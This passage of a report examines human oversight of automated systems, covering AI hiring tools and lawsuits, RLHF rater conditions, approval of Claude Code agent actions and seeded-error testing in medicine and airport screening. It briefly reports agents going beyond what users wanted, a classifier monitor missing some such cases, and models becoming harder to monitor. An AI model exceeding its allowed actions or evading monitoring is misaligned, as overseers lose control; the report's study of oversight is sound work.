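Oversight did reduce bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 23 for each job. Since 2023, the software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or skip before doing their own search. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

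The selection ratio is the rate at which women were selected divided by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. When recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves, it was 0.81. When they looked at the recommendations first, it was 0.85 overall, with 0.79 among the people they contacted from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards.

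Much of the improvement therefore came from candidates the AI had not put on its list. The recruiters could find these candidates because the interface let them search the whole database and Jobindex gave them time to do so. A recruiter who can only approve or reject the names on a list cannot add someone the software has missed.

When recruiters used the recommendations, their selections also became more balanced over the 27 months, although Jobindex never retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters needed time to learn the model's strengths and weaknesses. Jobindex both runs the tool and employs the recruiters, so it can keep the model stable while they learn and compare its recommendations with their decisions. An employer that buys its software may have to negotiate with the vendor to do either.

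The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratios also compare women and men in the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Kaya is also a Jobindex employee. But the recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender, so they were not simply adding women to balance the list.

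Good software can also make recruiters less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI. With higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

### Whose standard of fairness?

An overseer needs to know what counts as an unfair result. Many vendors use the "four-fifths" or 80% rule from EEOC guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. For example, there may be a case for bias if an employer hires 10% of the men it interviews but less than 8% of the women (Fortune, 2019). Kaya and Bogers caution that this is only a rule of thumb and may not be suitable in Europe.

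*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) considers how people detect unfair results as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness can be hard to detect when there are few candidates. Suppose a system selects three of ten candidates (30%) from one group and four of ten (40%) from another. The ratio of these rates is 75%, which fails a vendor's 80% standard, but selecting one more person from the first group would raise it to 100%.

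With such small numbers, even a fair process would usually fail the test. If each of the 20 candidates independently had a 35% chance of selection, the lower rate would be less than 80% of the higher one about 72% of the time. With 1,000 candidates in each group, this would almost never happen by chance. A ratio of 75% would then mean a difference of 100 people, a good reason to investigate.

A recruiter filling one vacancy therefore cannot tell from the ratio whether the software is biased. If they had the data, the employer's head office could combine results from many vacancies, and the vendor could combine results from many employers. Adding a person from the first group just to pass the test can itself be unlawful, because it means choosing someone on the basis of race or sex.

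The vendor's standard does not bind the recruiter unless the employer adopts it. The employer can set a different standard, but it has to obey discrimination law regardless of the software's documentation. If the employer gives no instructions, a recruiter who sees a fairness warning has to guess what to do.

This also makes it hard to measure how well recruiters oversee the software. Under the vendor's standard, the list with three people from one group and four from the other is faulty, and a recruiter who accepts it has missed an error. If the employer asks only whether everyone selected is well qualified, the list may be sound, in which case a recruiter who rejects it has raised a false alarm. The vendor and the employer have to agree on a standard before they can calculate a detection rate.

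### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may help to settle whether a software vendor is responsible when its customers reject job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. Employment discrimination law mainly applies to employers, and Workday was not the employer for the jobs he wanted, so his case relies on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. AI Standard of Care explains that if employers let Workday's software do part of the screening, Workday does that part on their behalf and can be directly liable for discrimination.

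The court accepted this theory as plausible when it refused to dismiss the case, but it has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the judge treated the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as a common policy. Workday objected that the effect of its tools could vary between employers. Law and the Workplace (2025) reported that the court rejected this objection because the applicants' common injury was being denied the chance to compete on equal terms.

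Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. That figure shows the potential scale of the case, but it is not the number of people rejected by AI, since recruiters also use the software to record their own decisions.

In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, reasoning that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If the court breaks up the claim, applicants would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).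 The court will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined the age claim. Of the employers the plaintiffs named, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, but the plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing back from employers in both groups.

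The argument is strong for employers that never used the features, but the similar outcomes are weak evidence about those that did. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so outcomes could look similar even if a ranking changed who was rejected. If recruiters read only the top of a sorted list, the vendor strongly influences their decisions, even if they make every final choice.

Evidence about the software's influence on hiring is spread across hundreds of employers. A vendor may know how its software ranked people but not how old they were, and the employers who know whom they hired may not have kept the rankings. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because it was missing from the data the plaintiffs had obtained.

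Some states are also making it harder for employers to shift the blame. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. If Workday's argument also succeeded there, the employer alone would be liable for bias it may have had no way to detect.

### New York's exemption for human judgement

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

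The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. One treats the score as decisive, so it needs an audit. The other believes its recruiters give the score no more weight than experience or references, so it concludes that the law does not apply. The vendor cannot determine whether the law applies, because it does not know how the recruiters weigh the score.

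The employer may not know either, because people in the Washington experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor. An employer could sincerely believe that its recruiters were using their own judgement while the software was largely determining their choices. In an article for Brookings, the same researchers argue that requiring a human in the loop does not do enough to address this influence. New York's law relies even more heavily on human judgement, which can exempt an employer from having its tool tested at all.

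For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers to see how they were responding to the law. They found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notices. The absence of a report shows neither compliance nor a violation, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Some employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion that the law did not apply.

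The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years, which is not very reassuring because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have little reason to complain.

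### Duties for vendors as well as employers

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that develop and supply recruitment tools. In November 2024 it reported that it had made almost 300 recommendations to them. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. Such guesses may be wrong, which makes them a poor basis for checking a tool for bias.

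The regulator also found that some vendors had wrongly described themselves as *processors* of personal data. A processor handles data on a customer's instructions, while a *controller* decides why and how to use them and has more extensive legal duties. A vendor that uses applicants' data to develop its own product makes some of those decisions. If it calls itself a processor, it leaves the employer to answer for the vendor's choices.

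Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers to tell their customers about a system's limitations, testing and known risks of discrimination. It required employers and other deployers to manage those risks, assess the system's impact and let people appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 after failing to agree on how to revise it.

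California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, address the central question in the Workday case. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, even through an automated system. A vendor whose software screens applicants for an employer could therefore be an agent under state law, although courts still have to decide which products perform such a function.

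Under separate privacy rules in California, a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such systems for hiring have until January 2027 to comply. A recruiter who rejects 110 unread applications with one click would not meet this test. The employer would have to give its recruiters enough time and authority, and it would probably need the vendor's help to teach them what a score means.

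## Does the same split affect how AI models are trained and AI agents supervised?

Hospitals, platforms and employers use people to check systems already in service, but AI developers also need human judgement during training, and they often get it through contractors. The developer builds the interface by designing the rating screen and writing the instructions, while firms such as GlobalLogic, Telus, Scale AI and Mercor supply the raters. The model can learn from a rater's mistake and repeat it in answers to millions of users.

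### From a click to a training signal

Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI start by choosing a task on a dashboard, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). They read a real user's conversation, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique several responses. An instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Developers train models on such judgements through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process. Raters say which responses they prefer, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to score highly with the reward model. The language model therefore learns whatever the reward model learned from the raters' choices, including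 any effects of a confusing instruction or a short deadline.

The reward model usually gives each response a score, and the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two responses is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the difference between their scores. Suppose ten raters compare a fluent answer that contains a factual error with a plainer answer that is correct. Given enough time, seven notice the error and choose the correct answer, which therefore scores 0.85 higher. Under a tight time limit, only four notice, and the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher. The developer would then be training its model to make fluent mistakes. Hiring 1,000 raters under the same time limit would only make the wrong result more certain.

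Random carelessness does less damage. If a fifth of the raters with enough time clicked at random, the correct answer's share would drop from 70% to 66%, still a majority. A contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst output, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. That may be right about one person, but a bad instruction or time limit pushes hundreds of people towards the same mistake.

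### How often raters agree

OpenAI worked closely with the contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 people through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. It gave them a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier project had agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the contractors were about as consistent as the people who designed such tasks.

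Two raters who independently choose between two responses, and who each pick the better one 84% of the time, will agree in about 73% of cases. But they would also agree if both followed the same bad instruction, a problem that also affects the audit scores of content moderators. The developer decides what counts as the better response. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could have reversed some of their own choices.

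*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports less success with Scale AI's raters, who received written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When choosing among four options, the researchers and raters agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper also warns against evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learnt to satisfy those raters. The InstructGPT team used different people for one such check, but they came from the same vendors, so both groups may have shared habits that the vendors had taught or selected for.

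People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The sample is small, and participants were choosing the answer they would rather receive, so a change of mood may have affected some choices. The researchers tested models only on comparisons where someone had called one response "much better".

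Unstable ratings can change what a model learns about harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A contractor's rule for excluding raters can therefore affect the developer's definition of harm. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, since removing raters also changes whose views count.

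Dismissing inconsistent raters will not fix a vague instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will look consistent, even if the developer meant something else. Such problems are common in research, where the instructions are often public. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology venues, in which 77% of the guidelines had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale.

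To find out whether a disagreement comes from the question or the person, the developer can repeat items with different wording or in a different order. The contractor has to make sure the same rater gets the repeats, so neither organisation can run this check alone.

### Five minutes per task

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, many of them raters on Google projects, between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, suggests that few of them work under conditions like those of the InstructGPT team. Only 15% called their training highly effective, and 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that such instructions caused 75% of all poor work.

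Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. If raters skip the longest tasks, the developer may get the least feedback on the responses that are hardest to check.

A Telus worker described having five minutes to review videos that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. The timer in the rating software would be useful for planning, but an employer that pays only for the time it allots gives its staff a reason to rush.

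The union found respondents through social media and workers' networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Many respondents also valued the flexible hours and the chance to work from home.

Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Google's guidelines for rating its chatbot Gemini used to instruct GlobalLogic's raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", as Android Authority reported. After the guidelines changed in late 2024, raters had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their field, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required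 a consent form.

Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A non-specialist can also give useful feedback on whether an answer is clear or follows the requested format. But somebody has to read the notes and keep a layperson's view of a medical answer separate from a doctor's.

Expertise costs more than the work covered by the union's survey, where the median wage was $15 an hour. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two ways to assess legal work, using 51 lawyers, 40 of them recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their field. They spent about 242 hours on 30 tasks, and the researchers valued this time at $48,500, or about $200 an hour.

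Google has said that its suppliers manage all terms of employment for raters, including pay and benefits, KQED reported in 2023. That is true of the contract, but competition for the work can still put pressure on raters. A worker told the union that the manager in charge of Google rating had warned people at a meeting to "get your times down" because they had not yet won the project. GlobalLogic, one of the suppliers, also hires some raters through at least seven other staffing firms, so a complaint about a confusing instruction may have to pass through two companies before it reaches Google.

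Raters may also find it hard to discuss their work with each other. A complaint covered by Fortune (2025) accused GlobalLogic of illegally restricting workers' communication, after a team leader circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that more than 200 contractors who worked on Gemini and Google's search summaries lost their jobs in 2025, and that internal documents described efforts to automate the rating.

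### Checking the checkers

Cox reports that OpenAI's rating projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom review the work of others. Among other things, the reviewers look for raters who let an AI do the rating, because the developer would then be paying for another program's output. Multiple contractors have lost their jobs over this. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI this way.

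Reviewers are not allowed to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it leaves wrongly accused raters with little to say in their defence. One contractor who admitted using AI described feeling "no joy in the work", which better detection would not have changed.

On another OpenAI project, Stagecraft, specialists recruited by Handshake AI write simulations of tasks from their own professions. Handshake reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time before it enters training, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Because OpenAI sees the work itself, it has a chance to notice when many people have misunderstood the same instruction.

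### Approving what an agent does

An *AI agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, changing files or ordering goods. The vendor designs the approval prompts, the settings that turn them off and the log of the agent's actions. The customer's employees approve or stop the actions, and the customer decides how much time they have for this and whether anyone reads the log.

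Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for users' approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and said that people stop paying close attention over time.

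A high approval rate is not evidence of inattention by itself, because most of what a good agent proposes should be approved. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 20 of the actions would do harm. One employee reads every request, while another rejects 30 at random:

| | Careful employee | Random employee |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 20 | 0.6 on average |
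| Harmless actions rejected | 10 | 29.4 on average |
| Detection rate | 100% | 3% |

Both employees have an approval rate of 97%, so the customer could not tell from an activity log that records only "approved" or "rejected" which one it had. The rate also covers only requests that still appear. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

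Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each is easier to relate to the goal. But users could have rejected many of those plans because they preferred a different approach, so the rejections don't show that users would notice a dangerous step.

### One dangerous command

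Anthropic also ran a test that can distinguish careful approval from careless approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command was a *seeded error*, a known fault placed among realistic cases to see whether people catch it, and approving it did no damage.

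Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but kept all the interruptions.

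The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a company's engineers, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Teams and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions, according to the company. Still, a vendor that finds its own approval screen failing 86% of the time has good reason to redesign it, even if a particular bank's engineers might do better.

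In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Administrators can set a different default or disable the mode. Unless a customer had set its own default, the vendor's change might have altered the job of staff the customer had trained to read every request.

In tests described in Anthropic's earlier post, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An employee who has approved nothing all day then has to judge the cases that the software flagged as most suspicious.

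Some users seem to oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Another Anthropic study, summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have learnt to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. However, more interruptions do not prove that they stopped the right actions.

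### Can anyone follow an agent in real time?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this approach is ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people, because it assumes a person can follow and halt the system's behaviour in real time. A radiologist can check one scan and one result before anything happens to the patient, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour. By the time its overseer has understood one action, the agent may have taken 20 more that depend on it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute added to this concern by reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

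Harm can also build up from actions that look acceptable one at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Someone approving each discount separately could easily have found it reasonable, yet the business had lost money by the end of the month. Dividing the work between organisations adds to the difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between companies that build models, those that build systems and those that use them.

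One reply is that not all useful oversight has to happen in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people review results over days or weeks and then change the system or how an organisation uses it. In the vending machine case, a minimum price would have stopped the sales below cost without anyone watching, and someone checking the accounts each week could have seen the effect of the discounts.

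Reviewing reversible actions together can also free up time for irreversible ones. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day and its overseer spends ten seconds on each, or 50 minutes in total. If 290 are edits that the overseer can undo, one 20-minute review at the end of the day could cover them. The remaining 30 minutes would allow three minutes for each of the ten actions the overseer can't undo. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar distinction. It lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because developers can examine and reverse those edits later, but the classifier checks actions that could do more damage.

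This works only if somebody has sorted the actions correctly. A developer can restore a deleted line of code, but nobody can take back a payment or a confidential file sent to a stranger. The vendor often can't tell which actions can be undone, because it doesn't know which of a customer's databases is a test copy and which holds live orders. Anthropic's classifier initially treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, and customers have to list their other systems. If a customer lists too few, its employees will face needless blocks, and if it lists too many, the agent may send data somewhere it shouldn't. The customer also has to give someone those 20 minutes at the end of the day, or the review will become another approval given without reading.

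## How do other industries test equipment with another organisation's staff?

Anthropic's seeded command measured how often paid testers would approve something dangerous, but it could not show how a particular customer's engineers would behave. Makers of medical devices, hospital software, airport scanners and aircraft have the same problem, because other organisations employ the people who use their products. Regulators and buyers in these industries have for years been running tests to address this problem.

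### Medical devices: users who don't work for the manufacturer

If using a medical device wrongly could cause serious harm, the FDA expects its manufacturer to run a *human factors validation* test before applying to sell it in the United States. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes how to run the test. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

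The participants have to represent the people who will use the device, with at least 15 from each distinct group. A pump for both nurses and patients at home would need at least 30 participants. The manufacturer's own employees may not take part, except in rare cases where only they would use the product. Participants carry out every *critical task*, meaning one that could seriously harm somebody if a user did it wrongly or not at all. They use the final version of the interface under realistic conditions, including dim lighting, several alarms or interruptions if these could affect how people use the device.

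Training has to be realistic too. If most users would get no training, the participants get none. If users would get some, the manufacturer trains the participants and then has to let time pass before the test, because people forget what they have learnt. A lunch break is sometimes enough, but the gap may need to be a day or more.

Observers record errors and close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it in time. They then interview the participants about what went wrong. There is no pass mark, but any errors that could cause serious harm should be ones that a better design could not prevent.

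After a failure, the manufacturer has to find the cause, change the design and test the changed parts again. It cannot promise more training or clearer instructions instead unless it has data showing that these would work. It also cannot promise to fix a known design flaw in the next version. These rules stop the interface builder from passing a design problem on to the staffing organisation, as happened under some of the hospital software contracts described earlier.

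Fifteen participants are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. They have a 79% chance of revealing a design flaw that affects one user in ten, but a 14% chance if it affects one in a hundred. The results are also weak evidence about any particular hospital. If a hospital cuts a two-hour training course to 20 minutes, its staff are no longer like the users the manufacturer tested, and the manufacturer may never find out.

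The FDA says many manufacturers have found that this work reduces the need for costly changes after launch, but it gives no figures. There is clearer evidence of what happens when nobody enforces such a standard. Vendors of electronic health records had to report usability tests to have their products certified under a separate federal programme. In 2015 Ratwani and colleagues examined these reports and found that 63% of the vendors had tested fewer than the recommended 15 users, according to Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards*. For systems intended for physicians, 17% had included no physicians, and another 12% gave too little detail to tell. These vendors were not going through FDA review, so the figures do not show that device manufacturers' testing had the same shortcomings.

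### Hospital ordering software: dangerous prescriptions for invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, tests prescribing software after hospitals have installed it. By then several organisations have shaped the software. One company may supply the record system and another the database of drug risks, while the hospital decides which warnings to switch on.

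To take the test, a hospital downloads details of 10 to 14 fictitious patients and enters them into its live record system. A clinician then prescribes these patients a set of drugs, many of which would be dangerous, for example because two drugs may be harmful in combination or a dose may be too high. Most of these orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The clinician records whether the system warns about or blocks each order, and the hospital's score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system catches.

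To guard against cheating, Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders and six hours to finish. Some of the orders are harmless, so a hospital can't do well by making its software warn about everything. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on the harmless orders or take too long, but this happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018 hospitals caught 98% of orders that conflicted with an allergy, but only 33% of those that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis. More recent averages are around 75%. *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (Leapfrog Group, 2026) reports that 90% of hospitals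 met Leapfrog's standard for ordering software in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. The pass mark is only 60% (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026), so a hospital can pass even if its software lets four in ten dangerous orders through without a warning.

The choice of record vendor explains little of the difference in scores between hospitals. Classen and colleagues attributed 9.9% of the variation to it, and each of the leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) covered 358 hospitals that all used the same drug database, Medi-Span, and found that the record vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation. However, more than three-quarters of these hospitals had the same record vendor, so differences between vendors could account for less of the variation.

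Co and colleagues also gave the test to Medi-Span with every warning switched on and no hospital involved. It scored 94%. Hospitals that used it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and their individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%. Even within one group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and database, scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89%.

The results don't prove that the hospitals made a good product worse. Two of the study's authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and a hospital that switched on every warning would probably exhaust its staff. Some warnings also depend on information that only the hospital can supply. For instance, Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a foetus, but many hospitals struggle to keep an accurate record of which patients are pregnant. Medi-Span itself caught only half of the orders to give a drug by the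 wrong route, such as an injection into the spine instead of a vein, while hospitals caught 95%. Some hospitals prevent this error by removing the dangerous option from the ordering menu, so they need no warning. The company is now improving its checks.

A hospital with a poor result sees its score in each category, but not which orders it missed, unless the error could have killed the patient. Leapfrog publishes the results, which seems to encourage hospitals to improve. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) compared hospitals that had scored just below 50% in 2017 with those just above. The two groups were probably very similar, but those below 50% got a worse public rating. A year later, the lower-rated hospitals' scores had risen by 8.4 percentage points more than the others'. The estimate is imprecise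 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8 points), though a simpler analysis also found an effect, of 4.7 points. There was no sign that the lower-rated hospitals had raised their scores by adding needless warnings.

Hospitals with more experience of the test also score higher. *Assessing the safety of electronic health records*, by Holmgren, Co and colleagues, reports an average of 55.2% for hospitals taking the test for the first time and 70.3% for those in their eighth year. The test may not account for all of this difference, because hospitals that keep volunteering may simply care more about safety.

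Higher scores are associated with less harm to patients, but it is hard to say how much of this is causal. Co and colleagues cite a study by Leung and colleagues in which preventable drug injuries were 43% less frequent for every 5% increase in the score. If that effect were causal and held across the whole scale, raising a score by 20 points would prevent almost 90% of these injuries, which seems implausible. Hospitals with high scores probably do other things well too.

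The test's largest gap is that it stops when the warning appears. Clinicians override most drug warnings, as described earlier, and a hospital could get a perfect score even if its clinicians ignored every one. The test is also voluntary. Leapfrog used to grade hospitals that did not take part in its survey, but after a federal court in Florida ruled in favour of five hospitals, Leapfrog withheld safety grades from 450 non-participants in spring 2026. It is appealing the ruling.

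### Airport screening: fake guns in real bags

Airport tests include the decision made by the security officer, called a screener, who inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a bag during the inspection. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious. The system then reveals whether the threat was fake, and if it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get a fake threat.

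These images are seeded errors in everyday work, and they improve screeners' attention as well as measuring it. A screener may never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The work is often divided between organisations. In the United Kingdom, for example, the defence technology company QinetiQ creates and manages the images under a national security programme, and airport screeners look for them.

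Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 *covert tests*, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the fake images. Those who did better on the fake images also did better in the covert tests. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the fake images would correspond to a rise from 79% to about 85% in a screener's chance of finding a real item.

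The projection score is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overstates how many real threats they would find. It also does not measure false alarms. The system at this airport counted how often screeners rejected bags without a fake threat, but many of those bags contained another banned item, such as a large bottle of liquid.

EU rules require additional training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. These consequences are fair only if the scores reflect skill rather than luck. Buser and colleagues measured this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance. A common recommendation is a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 fake threats per screener. In the last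 six months of the study it took 324, and 82% of the screeners had not seen that many.

The requirement rose because the screeners were finding more than 90% of the fake threats by then, which left little difference between the best and the rest. The screeners may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images, and the data could not show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but a screener could still have seen the same gun many times.

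Some images also look artificial. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray is flat. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search for threats in 600 images from an airport. About one image in six had such a flaw. Badly aligned threats were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the alignment problem, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, and airports could reduce it by projecting threats into moderately full bags instead of onto loose items in a tray.

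Covert tests avoid these problems because the items are real, but they are expensive and much less frequent. Buser and colleagues had an average of two or three covert tests per screener, compared with more than 1,000 projected images. The results also depend heavily on how well the testers hide the items. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. According to Security Magazine, ABC News reported in 2015 that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Nobody can say how much worse they were than the European screeners without knowing how hard those tests were.

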